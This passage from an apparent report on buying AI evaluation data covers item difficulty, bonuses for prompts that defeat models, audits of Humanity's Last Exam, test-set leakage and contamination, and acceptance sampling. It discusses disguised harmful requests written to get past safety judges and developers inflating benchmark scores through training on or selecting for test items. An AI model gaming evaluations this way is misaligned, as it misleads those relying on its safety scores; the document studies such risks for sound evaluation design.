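| Clever disguise | 2 | 0.5 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46 points |
| Extreme disguise | 2 | 4 | 0.03% | 0.25% | 0.2 points |
| Ambiguous request | 0.2 | 0.5 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 5 points |

The clever disguise separates the two systems well. The extreme one defeats both, so it cannot show which is safer. The ambiguous request barely separates them either, because the judge's verdict on it is close to random. Yet averaged across the two systems, the ambiguous request and the clever disguise each succeed half the time, so a bonus based on attack success rate would pay the same for each.

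Statisticians measure how much information an item provides about a system's ability as a²P(1 − P). For the stronger system, this is about 0.79 for the clever disguise and 0.01 for each of the other prompts, so the buyer would need about 80 ambiguous requests to learn as much about that system as from one clever disguise.

An item can even have negative discrimination, meaning that weak systems score higher on it than strong ones. This can happen when the answer key is wrong, because strong systems give the right answer more often and are marked wrong for it.

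Estimating a and b takes results from many systems. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, used predictions from 90 models and added a third parameter for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. A buyer of safety prompts will rarely have 90 systems. With five or six, it can at least set aside prompts that every system fails and prompts that the better systems fail more often than the weaker ones.

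### A bonus when a model fails

The most direct rule is to pay writers extra whenever a chosen model fails. *Beat the Machine*, which Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost first presented in 2011, describes an early example. Workers on Mechanical Turk searched for web pages that a classifier, a program that sorts pages into categories, got wrong. One classifier detected hate speech and another detected adult content. Workers earned one cent for every five pages they submitted and up to 50 cents for each error that trusted judges confirmed.

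The first design failed because workers had to wait up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded. The researchers added instant feedback from the classifier, but workers then submitted harmless pages that the classifier had labeled hateful. The researchers wanted hateful pages it had missed, which were much harder to find. Some workers submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong.

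The researchers responded by making each kind of error a separate task. They also tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence, so workers earned the most for finding its most confident errors.

In the final version, the classifier had mislabeled 27% of the pages that workers submitted for hate speech. The usual check, a random sample weighted towards pages the classifier was unsure about, found errors in 9%. For adult content, the error rate was more than 25% among workers' submissions and 16% in the usual check. The classifier had been completely confident in a quarter of the errors that workers found. These percentages are shares of the pages inspected and leave out the time workers spent searching, so they do not show that the method was cheaper overall.

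Attenberg and colleagues also found that the errors formed patterns rather than being isolated. A developer can fix a pattern, but patterns also make it very profitable for a writer to reuse a disguise. With a $2 price and a $6 bonus, a writer who applies a working disguise to a new request every two minutes earns $240 an hour. The contract should therefore pay for each disguise only once, or at least pay much less for later uses.

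Language researchers later adopted a similar method, called adversarial collection, in which writers try items on a model and submit the ones it gets wrong. The 2020 dataset ANLI, which tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, used this method in three rounds, each against a stronger model. Dynabench, launched soon afterwards, made the method available on a permanent online platform. The contest described in *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* applied it to pictures, rewarding people for finding images that models misclassified.

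Nangia and colleagues cite evidence that when writers try to defeat a particular model, the resulting dataset can be biased towards that model's quirks. Suppose systems A and B each fail on 10% of all prompts, and B fails on 30% of the prompts that defeat A. If the buyer pays only for prompts that defeat A, then A will fail on nearly every prompt in the finished set and B on 30%. B will look more than three times as safe as A, even though they fail equally often across all prompts.

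Writers can also earn a bonus by luck, because language models do not always give the same response to the same prompt. If a system fails on a prompt 3% of the time, a writer who tries it 20 times has a 46% chance of seeing at least one failure. Writers can also earn bonuses from the judge's mistakes. If a system fails on 3% of prompts and the judge wrongly flags 2% of its safe responses, about 39% of the bonuses will be for safe responses. Writers who notice which topics the judge often gets wrong have an incentive to keep writing about them.

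### A bonus when experts succeed and others fail

A buyer can guard against ambiguous items by requiring that some people get them right. Twenty-two freelancers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, wrote the questions for *QuALITY* (2021), a test of reading comprehension on long texts. They received feedback on their questions and a bonus for each one that readers with plenty of time could answer but most readers with only seconds to skim the text got wrong. The writers averaged $21.05 an hour, including bonuses.

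Specialists wrote the questions for GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They could earn bonuses when other experts in their field answered correctly and people from outside it did not. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the outsiders got 34% right, despite spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. Experts got 65% right, or 74% excluding questions they later identified as flawed.

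The hardest part of GPQA, called Diamond, has 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. This is a much stricter filter than requiring only that a model fail. If a four-option question is meaningless and everyone guesses, a model will fail it 75% of the time, but the chance that two experts both choose the keyed answer and at least two of three outsiders miss it is only about 5%.

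The rule works less well when even experts seldom know the answer. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting for pathogens that could be used as weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* cites a finding from the biosecurity organization SecureBio that the median expert scores below 31% on the test, even when answering only questions in their own speciality. If two such experts succeeded independently, both would be right on less than 10% of questions. In practice they would tend to succeed on the same questions, so the share would be higher, but a buyer who required two correct experts would still reject most of the set. The buyer could instead show reviewers the proposed answer and ask them to refute it, but they might accept a plausible mistake.

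Pay for tests of dangerous abilities can also depend on how demanding the task is for a person. METR, for example, offered a bounty of $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete the task. This gave developers no reason to look for one model's weaknesses, but it did give them a reason to overstate how long a task takes.

For a safety prompt, two specialists might fill the role of the correct expert by agreeing that the request is harmful and that a full answer would give real help. Systems that fail to recognize the harm would fill the role of the outsiders. The specialists would agree more easily on explosives than on hate speech.

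### Training writers with expert feedback

A buyer can train people to write hard items instead of paying for each one. Nangia and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial on Mechanical Turk. They assigned each worker one of four methods for writing multiple-choice questions about a short text, and collected about 1,500 questions from each group.

One group only wrote questions, and another also wrote a short justification for each. The other two groups took a tutorial and then wrote questions in three small rounds. After each round, the workers received feedback on their questions, and only the best 80% could continue. Researchers graded the questions in one of these groups, while successful crowdworkers did most of the grading in the other.

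The researchers measured difficulty by how much better people did than two language models. The figures below use only questions on which everyone who checked them agreed:

| Group | Cost per question | People's lead over RoBERTa | People's lead over UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | $1.75 | 7.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Written justifications | $2.00 | 5.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Feedback from crowdworkers | $5.00 | 9.7 points | 1.4 points |
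| Feedback from experts | $3.76 | 13.9 points | 6.7 points |

Expert feedback roughly doubled people's lead over both models. Crowdworker feedback cost more and helped with only one model, probably because crowdworkers could not grade consistently. Their agreement with each other was 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for the experts.

The workers' justifications did not help. In a sample of 100, about 48 were copies or near-copies of others, and nearly all of those were trivial remarks that could apply to any question. The workers had not been offered a reward for good justifications. Experts may benefit more from writing them. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of mathematics questions, several contributors found mistakes in their own questions while writing out the solutions.

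The trial cannot separate the benefit of feedback from the benefit of keeping only the best writers, because the expert group was given feedback and also narrowed to the best writers. Only about a fifth of the workers who finished the tutorial reached the final round. A buyer may not care which of the two helped, as long as the combination works.

Most of the extra cost was training, which a larger order would spread over more questions. Including the experts' own time, each question cost $4.23, so training added about $3,900. If the same training covered 12,000 questions, each would cost about $2.08. This estimate is optimistic because an order that large would need more writers.

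Some of the extra difficulty was noise. On all the questions that ten people had checked, RoBERTa's accuracy was 6.6 points lower for the expert-feedback group than for the group that only wrote, but people's accuracy was also 3.1 points lower. On this wider set, the gap between people and UnifiedQA was no larger for the expert-feedback group. The harder questions were not more original either. Generic ones such as "Which of the following is true?" made up 15% of the questions written with expert feedback, compared with 3% from the group without it. The models were also small and are now very old.

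A better specification might be cheaper than any of this. Nangia and colleagues found that two existing datasets were harder than all four of theirs. The instructions for those two datasets specified particular kinds of reasoning, such as working out causes or the order of events. The texts also differed, so the instructions may not fully explain the difference in difficulty.

### The prizes for Humanity's Last Exam

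*Humanity's Last Exam* is the best-documented attempt to get difficult questions by offering prizes. Its organizers, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, wanted academic questions that no current model could answer. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500 (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025). The prizes totaled $500,000, an average of $200 for each of the 2,500 questions in the final set, though most of those questions won nothing. Contributors of accepted questions could also become co-authors of the paper.

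Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on several leading models. All of the models had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, and some 13,000 questions passed and went to expert reviewers. The reviewers did not have to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

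This kind of filter concentrates mistakes, because every model will usually fail a question whose official answer is wrong, however easy the question is. If only 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers and all of those got through, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 that passed. Reviewers were supposed to remove them, but five minutes is not long to check a question at the limits of a field.

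### What the audits found

The organizers first paid the public to find errors. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the exam's leaderboard page, records that this scheme ended on 21 March 2025 and that they removed every error people had correctly reported. Auditors have since found many more:

| Auditor | Questions covered | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Public set | 15.4% |
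| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | About 18%, or 25% with a single reviewer |
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | About 29% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 questions | 46% needed revision and another 28% stayed uncertain |

The two audits define wrong answers differently. Phan and colleagues counted answers that experts disagreed with. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, looked for answers that conflict with published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The jump from 18% to 25% when one reviewer decides alone suggests that much of the gap between the audits comes from differences in method.

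In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts, language models and their own staff check every question in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and could not settle 689. The 1,832 revised or unsettled questions are an alarming total, but they include some where only the written explanation was faulty, which does not affect scores.

The test results allow a better estimate of the errors that matter. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, a gain of 38 points, on text questions whose wording or answer had been revised. It gained ten points on the full set of text questions. If that gain came entirely from the revised questions, they make up about 26% of the set (9.95 ÷ 38.04). The figures for most of the other models give almost the same share.

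One faulty question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. Systems had to say how often the second model accepts the draft when both are the same model. In theory it always does, but the official answer was that it sometimes doesn't, because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. A system that understood the algorithm was therefore marked wrong.

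Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes two of the eight models they tested. They also used models' answers to help decide what to revise, which could have moved some official answers towards the answers models tend to give. But experts made the final decisions, and the ranking of the main models hardly changed.

These audits show that a large prize does not guarantee correct items, but they do not show that the prize caused the errors. The model filter and the short review would probably have let many errors through without any prize, and the organizers chose the winners by quality. Auditing a random sample of the questions that models had solved would help test the filter's role. If 5% of those had wrong answers, compared with 26% of the questions that passed the filter, the filter would probably be the main cause. Comparing the winning questions with the other accepted ones would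 be a better test of the prizes' effect.

A safety prompt has no answer key, but paying writers a bonus for defeating models leads to similar faults. A writer might submit a request that is not harmful, or one on the border between two rules, and collect the bonus when the judge flags a reasonable response. Removing such prompts later is harder than correcting a chemistry answer, because reviewers cannot use published literature to decide whether they belong in the set.

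### Why the scores are not failure rates

Even when every item is sound, a test set selected for difficulty cannot show how often a system fails in ordinary use. The University of Sydney (2026) pointed out that scores on Humanity's Last Exam were low at launch partly because the organizers had rejected questions that models could answer. In the hate-speech study, the classifier was wrong about more than a quarter of the pages that paid workers submitted. But in an example that Attenberg and colleagues give, where hate speech makes up 0.1% of web pages and the classifier misses 5% of it, only one page in 20,000 is a missed case.

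A buyer who also wants to know how often a system fails on ordinary requests has to pay for a separate sample of them, with no bonus for difficulty, and report that result separately. If a system fails on 1% of 10,000 ordinary requests and 40% of 2,000 hard ones, the combined failure rate is 7.5%, which is far from the rate for either group.

Using several target models reduces the risk that items exploit one model's quirks. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* accepted a question if no more than three of five models solved it. This rule is looser than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, and it keeps questions that only some models solve. However, contributors could see the models' replies, and many revised their questions in response, sometimes after the question had qualified. A buyer could let writers practise on two models and base the bonus on three others the writers cannot test.

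The buyer should also hold back the bonus until someone independent has checked the item. For a safety prompt, the checker could run it ten times on each hidden model and ask two reviewers whether the request and the responses are harmful. Items that every model fails need the closest check. The organizers of *Benchmarks in Leipzig* sent those questions back to their authors for another review, although an outsider would be more likely to spot a mistake the author had missed.

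These checks make each bonus more expensive. If checking a prompt costs $3 and only half the prompts qualify for a $6 bonus, the buyer spends $12 for each one that qualifies, half of it on checks. Writers will also want a larger bonus if they fail half the time. To earn $12 an hour from prompts that take forty minutes each, they would need a $12 bonus for each success on top of the $2 they get for every prompt.

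### How quickly bought difficulty fades

When GPQA came out, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 39% of the Diamond questions correctly. GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, scored about 3% on Humanity's Last Exam, which launched in January 2025. Early in 2026, Zhai and colleagues measured 40% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the exam's original text questions. By August, the best score recorded by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, was 55.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If about a quarter of the exam's questions are faulty, even a perfect system might not score much above 80%, so 55.5% is closer to the highest achievable score than it appears.

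In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. The company's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists the original exam and GPQA Diamond as legacy evaluations. The original exam served its intended role for 21 months, which works out to about $24,000 of prize money per month, though the refined version keeps some of the exam's value.

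Safety prompts that are hard because they disguise a harmful request may become outdated even faster. A developer can block a known disguise by adding it to a filter, without making the model any more capable. Plain harmful requests don't rely on a disguise, so they lose less of their value as tests. A buyer who wants a test set to last should probably spend less of the budget on disguised requests.

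Buyers still offer prizes for difficult items, but what counts as difficult has changed. In November 2026, Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam, which tests simple everyday tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture. A three-week contest alongside it offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

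Tasks that a system handles inconsistently are hard to find by trying each prompt once. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) grouped 544 prompts into families of four related ones. The five best models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try, but got all four right in only 85.8% of families on average. A buyer of safety test sets could pay the bonus for a family of requests that a system handles inconsistently, which would reward writers for finding unreliable behaviour as well as outright failure.

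## Ownership, reuse and leakage of test items

Hard items lose their value gradually as models improve, but any item can lose it much faster if a developer trains on it. Safety prompts are particularly easy to exploit this way because any developer can write the right response, such as a refusal to a request for a fake charity appeal, whereas someone who obtains a mathematics problem still needs the solution.

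A purchased item can reach a model's training data by at least seven routes, and a contract term bears on each:

| Route | Contract term |
|---|---|
| The buyer publishes the item | Ownership and the licence for published items |
| The supplier resells or adapts it | Exclusivity |
| A writer reuses it for another client | Ownership and confidentiality, in the writer's own contract |
| The supplier also sells training data to developers | Conflict of interest |
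| A developer that funds the set can read it | Access |
| An intruder copies it from the supplier | Security and deletion |
| An evaluator sends it to a model's provider during a test | Limits on storing prompts and training on them |

### Resale and reuse

MLCommons owns every AILuminate prompt, so it decides what to publish. Ownership gives it less control over whether suppliers reuse their ideas. Copyright generally protects wording but not ideas, so a supplier that has handed over a prompt about a fake charity for orphans could write another customer a prompt about a fake charity for flood victims. To prevent this, an exclusivity clause needs to cover templates and variants as well as the exact text.

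According to Ghosh and colleagues' appendix on benchmark failures, MLCommons prohibits suppliers from licensing the data to several parties and avoids public sources. But it did not search the web for the prompts it received, and it does not monitor the internet for leaked ones. It also chose not to include canaries, which are distinctive pieces of text that help an evaluator find out later whether a model was trained on the set.

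Exclusivity can be expensive. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI's newsletter about the market for simulated tasks used to train AI agents. Two founders independently told them that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. At that ratio, 12,000 prompts that cost $24,000 without exclusivity would cost $96,000 to $120,000 with it. The ratio is probably smaller for safety prompts, which fewer customers want. Still, the price gap suggests that suppliers expect to sell the same work several times, so a buyer who pays a low price without an exclusivity clause should probably assume that the supplier will sell the items to others too.

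The buyer's contract binds the supplier but not the supplier's writers. A writer who keeps a file of 200 prompts could submit them to a second supplier and earn another $400 in a few minutes. Neither supplier would notice, because neither sees the other's files. The buyer can require the supplier to put the same ownership and confidentiality terms in its contracts with writers, but an honest writer could still think of the same scam scenario when writing prompts for each supplier.

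### One pool, two test sets

MLCommons drew AILuminate's practice and official sets at random from one pool. It publishes 1,200 prompts, a tenth of the practice set, provides the rest on request, and keeps further prompts in reserve.

The appendix lists among the adopted safeguards a licence that prohibits training on the sample set. But the 1,200 public prompts carry a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone reuse them for any purpose if they give credit. Perhaps the ban applies only to the full practice set.

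Random drawing makes the two sets equally hard on average, but it also separates near-duplicates. Suppose a supplier wrote ten variants of one prompt, and all ten ended up among the 24,000. The chance that at least one variant is in each set is

1 − 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 99.8%

The public prompts are 5% of the 24,000, so the chance that at least one variant is public is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The risk is lower for smaller families:

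| Variants in the family | Chance of landing in both sets | Chance that at least one is public |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 94% | 23% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 40% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 64% |

These figures are illustrative, because MLCommons has not published the sizes of its families. Families of ten may be rare, since MLCommons barred variants that were too similar.

In the worst case, the official set would consist entirely of families of ten, and training on one prompt would make a system safe on all its variants. About 37% of the official prompts would then have a variant among the public ones, so a developer that trained on the public prompts could cut its violation rate from 5% to about 3.2%. Training on the whole practice set would cut it to about 0.01%, below the 0.1% limit for AILuminate's top grade, Excellent. Real training would not carry over so perfectly from one wording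 to another.

Comparing a system's scores on the two sets would not reveal the problem, because both scores would rise together. New prompts from the same pool would also be related to prompts in the practice set.

A buyer can avoid all this by randomly assigning each whole family of test items to either the practice set or the official set. A developer that trained on the practice set would then do well on that set but no better than before on the official one, and the gap would be easy to see. MLCommons could identify many of the families from its suppliers' templates, but it would need software to find the rest.

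MLCommons may also permanently ban a system whose developer breaks its integrity rules, which discourage methods that raise the score without making the system correspondingly safer. It checks compliance through technical measures and periodic declarations from developers. A ban is a serious threat to a company that advertises its grade, but a weaker one to a company that never planned to submit another system.

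### Suppliers that also sell training data

A supplier that sells both training data and test items can give a developer an advantage without sharing any test items. If the same writers use the same guidelines and templates for both, the training data will resemble the test. A model can do better on questions from writers whose work it has already trained on, as Geva and colleagues found for older models.

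The businesses of selling tasks for training and for benchmarking overlap a great deal. The tasks that Barber and Denain describe can be used for either, and an employee at one company estimated that requests for training were 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarking. Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell such tasks too. Suppliers don't always know how their customers use the tasks.

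A conflict-of-interest clause could require the supplier to disclose which developers it works for and to use different writers for test orders than for those developers' orders. If there are too few specialist writers to divide this way, as there may be for biological weapons, the buyer could at least ask for separate templates and example prompts.

A supplier's ownership can also change after the sale. When Meta became a part-owner of Scale AI in 2025, other AI companies moved work elsewhere to keep Meta from seeing their data, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Their decision to move work does not show that Meta obtained any test items. Scale AI continued to produce evaluations. A buyer worried about such access could reserve the right to have its items deleted if a developer acquires a stake in the supplier.

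### Who could read FrontierMath

The best-known dispute about access concerns FrontierMath, a set of new, unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, while other models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that the public learned this only on the day of the o3 announcement.

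After a contractor complained online, Epoch AI apologized and explained its terms with OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a 50-problem holdout set that Epoch AI was still finalizing. OpenAI would receive the problems in that set but not the solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

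Epoch AI needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly, which it requested before announcing the benchmark and received shortly before the o3 announcement. It did not reveal OpenAI's ownership and access until January 2025. The contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was sponsoring them, but many of them did not know. Most had believed their work would stay private and only Epoch AI would use it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

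OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote at the time that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". This denial is broader than a promise not to train, because a developer can also use a test to choose between versions of a model. The terms show that OpenAI could have used the problems, but they do not show that it did.

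Later results give a little evidence about a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. In Tier 4, an expansion with the hardest problems, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI holds out the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems across two runs, five of them from the held-out set. It solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had not seen and 11% of those OpenAI had seen. Training on the problems should produce the opposite pattern. With only eight solved problems, the difference could easily be chance, and it is not evidence about o3.

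If an AI developer funds a safety test set, the buyer has to withhold the prompts from that developer. Withholding the solutions, as Epoch AI planned for its 50 problems, would not protect the set, because a developer that has the prompts can write its own refusals. The contract should also state any ban on training and let the buyer name the funder from the start.

### Breaches at data suppliers

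Even if a supplier obeys every clause about resale, an outsider can still obtain the test items. Two incidents at companies that supply AI developers are well documented.

In 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI had been managing projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents, including internal instructions and training data, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Anyone with the link could also edit some of the files.

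The attack on Mercor in March 2026 began with malicious code that someone had inserted into versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool, to steal login details from any system that installed them. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) says the intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. Claims that the data included customers' datasets were unconfirmed in April, when Nolan (2026) reported the breach in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

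In June, Mercor (2026) said the March data breach had a "very limited" effect on customer information and that all frontier labs had since increased their work with the company. But Meta said it had ended its work with Mercor after the breach, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

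Neither case establishes that a test item reached a model:

| | Scale AI, 2025 | Mercor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders could open files | Yes | Yes |
| An outsider downloaded data | Not established | Yes |
| The files included test items | Not established | Not established |
| A developer trained on them | No evidence | No evidence |

The most useful detail for a buyer is Mercor's explanation that its customers lost so little because many of them operate on their own platforms. Mercor has an interest in saying so, but an intruder at the supplier does have less to steal if writers type their prompts directly into the buyer's system. If they don't, the contract can require the supplier to delete its copies within, say, 30 days of acceptance. The buyer cannot easily verify the deletion, and the supplier may want to keep some copies in case of a dispute, though the buyer could hold the records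 for both sides.

The clause should cover everyone else who handles the items. MLCommons, for example, hired two companies to label systems' responses to practice prompts, so those companies had access to prompts they had not written.

### Sending prompts to a model's provider

An evaluator can also expose a confidential test set by using it. Many commercial models run only on their provider's computers, so the evaluator has to send every prompt to the provider through an API. Ghosh and colleagues accessed some of the systems they tested this way.

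The evaluator can ask the provider to agree not to store the prompts or train on them. The AILuminate appendix lists the stricter option of confirming with the provider's engineers that they will not record the prompts. It also states that MLCommons does not allow evaluation on demand, which limits how often a developer can run the test. The surest protection is to run the model on the evaluator's own computers, but few providers of leading commercial models would allow that.

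The evaluator's software is another weak point. Evaluators use LiteLLM, the tool behind the Mercor breach, to send prompts to many companies' models in a common format. Evaluators who installed a malicious version could also have had their login details stolen.

### Ordering a replica to detect contamination

If test items may have leaked, the buyer can order new ones like them and compare models' scores on the two sets. Scale AI did this for GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the replica, GSM1k, which has 1,205 problems written without help from any language model.

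Writers saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps to solve. Trusted annotators reviewed each problem, other people solved it without seeing the answer, and a separate team audited it. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed. The researchers then discarded 170 of those so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8k. They had to order about 1.75 problems for every one they kept.

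A replica of a test set is useful only if it is as hard as the original. GSM1k was written to replicate GSM8k. When people had to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8k problems. Two language models built before GSM8k came out did about equally well on both.

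Some newer models were less accurate on the new problems than on the old ones, by up to 8%. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of 2024 showed hardly any drop. Even Phi-2, whose accuracy fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so it had not simply memorized the old ones.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether leaked problems explained the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfitted models assigned the text a fairly low probability. Another group of models had trained on a few GSM8k problems without any apparent benefit. The researchers suggest that some developers collected training data resembling the benchmark, or chose the version of a model that scored best on it. A ban on copying test items would not prevent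 either practice.

Evaluators can instead estimate how much of a test a model has seen and reduce its score accordingly. *DCR* (2025) gives the small model Qwen2.5-7B a contamination risk of 36.1% on the same benchmark and cuts its accuracy by that proportion, from 59.5% to 38.0%. This method assumes that contamination inflates scores proportionally, which is a strong assumption because Zhang and colleagues found models that had seen test problems and gained nothing. A replica costs more but measures the drop directly.

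A buyer of safety prompts could follow the same plan by giving the old specification to new writers and testing both sets on models released before the first set came out. If those models fail equally often on both, the sets are probably about equally hard. Suppose a newer system violates the rules on 2% of 1,200 old prompts and 5% of 1,200 new ones. If the prompts are independent, a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. But it could arise without leakage if the developer fixed a weakness that the old prompts happened to test more often.

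### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Hiding test items makes them harder to train on, but it also keeps outsiders from finding faults. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June, 19 months after the benchmark's launch. It addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and 12 of the remaining 338 are public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the problems.

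Humanity's Last Exam also contained many faulty questions, but most of them were public, so outside auditors could find them. Users of the scores could then learn about the errors without waiting for the owner to investigate.

Publishing a random sample can provide some of both benefits. Anyone can read AILuminate's 1,200 public prompts, and if they are typical of the practice set, they are a fair guide to the quality of the hidden set. A public sample would still be a fair guide if the set were divided by whole families, provided the families were assigned at random.

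Another option is to decide in advance when to release the items. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k when three open models with different origins reached 95% accuracy or in June 2025, whichever came first. Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, which used the set, is marked as deprecated since January 2025, and the data is now public as Scale AI's *gsm1k*. The researchers also held back at most 170 finished problems that they had never sent to any provider. If a system had done much worse on these than on the rest, they would have had reason to suspect a leak. But with so few problems, the margin of error on a score of 90% would have been at least 4.5 points either way, too wide to detect a small leak.

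A release date doesn't help people who rely on the scores before that date. The owner could let an independent auditor read a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. If 42% of the items are faulty and the auditor recognizes only half of the faults, reading ten items gives a 91% chance of finding at least one. For safety prompts, the auditor should also use software to check the whole set for near-duplicates, and should have no financial ties to the supplier or to any developer being tested.

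The owner can also publish a cryptographic hash of the hidden file before testing begins. A hash is a short code computed from the file that does not reveal its contents. When the owner later releases the prompts, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that these are the prompts behind the published grades. Changing even a comma changes the hash, so the owner would have to publish a new one, with a date and a reason, after each correction.

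## Inspecting deliveries and paying on acceptance

Correcting a test set after publication can mean withdrawing grades that people have already relied on, so buyers prefer to find faults before they pay. Reading all 12,000 prompts would take 400 hours. Manufacturers with the same problem use acceptance sampling, in which the buyer inspects a random sample and rejects the whole delivery if the sample contains too many defects.

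### Reading a sample

The US military originally used acceptance sampling to judge equipment on delivery. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, adapted it to labelled data. A plan consists of two numbers: n, the number of items the buyer reads, and c, the largest number of defects the buyer will tolerate. If a share p of the delivery is defective, then

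chance of acceptance = sum, for k from 0 to c, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. (The formula is an approximation that works well when the sample is a small part of the delivery.)

To choose n and c, the two sides agree on an acceptable defect rate, an unacceptable one, and how often the inspection may misjudge each. Suppose 2% is acceptable and 8% is not. They allow a 5% chance of rejecting a delivery with 2% defects, called the producer's risk, and a 10% chance of accepting one with 8%, called the consumer's risk. The smallest plan that meets both limits samples 98 items and accepts the delivery if no more than four are defective. Rounded up to 100 items, the inspection takes one reader about three hours and twenty minutes.

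| True defect rate | Read 100, allow 4 | Read 25, allow 1 | Read 100, allow none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.7% accepted | 97% | 37% |
| 2% | 95% | 91% | 13% |
| 3% | 82% | 83% | 5% |
| 5% | 44% | 64% | 0.6% |
| 8% | 9% | 39% | 0.02% |

A buyer who reads 25 prompts and allows one defect tolerates the same 4%, but would accept 39% of deliveries that are 8% defective. If the buyer allowed no defects, they would reject 87% of the deliveries that both sides had agreed were good enough.

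Double sampling saves some reading. The buyer reads 50 prompts, accepts the delivery if at most one is defective, and rejects it if more than four are. Otherwise, the buyer reads another 50 and accepts the delivery if at most four of the 100 are defective. A delivery with 2% defects takes an average of 63 readings instead of 100, but the chance of accepting a delivery with 8% defects rises from 9% to 13%.

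An inspector's mistakes can affect the result as much as the inspection plan. An inspector who wrongly flags 3% of sound prompts makes a perfect delivery look 3% defective, so the buyer would reject it 18% of the time. Testing each category separately also raises the risk of rejecting acceptable work. If a supplier delivers 12 categories of 1,000 prompts, each with 2% defects, there is about a 40% chance that at least one category will fail.

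The buyer also has to pick the rows at random from the whole file. Defects tend to cluster, because a writer who misunderstands a definition will get a long run of prompts wrong. A buyer who reads only the first 100 rows may be checking just one writer's work.

### What AILuminate's spot checks could find

After delivery, 15 volunteers each checked 30 to 50 AILuminate prompts for realism, across four languages. Ghosh and colleagues report that all the suppliers "generally satisfied" this and the other quality checks. They do not state a maximum acceptable number of unrealistic prompts, so this was a spot check rather than acceptance sampling.

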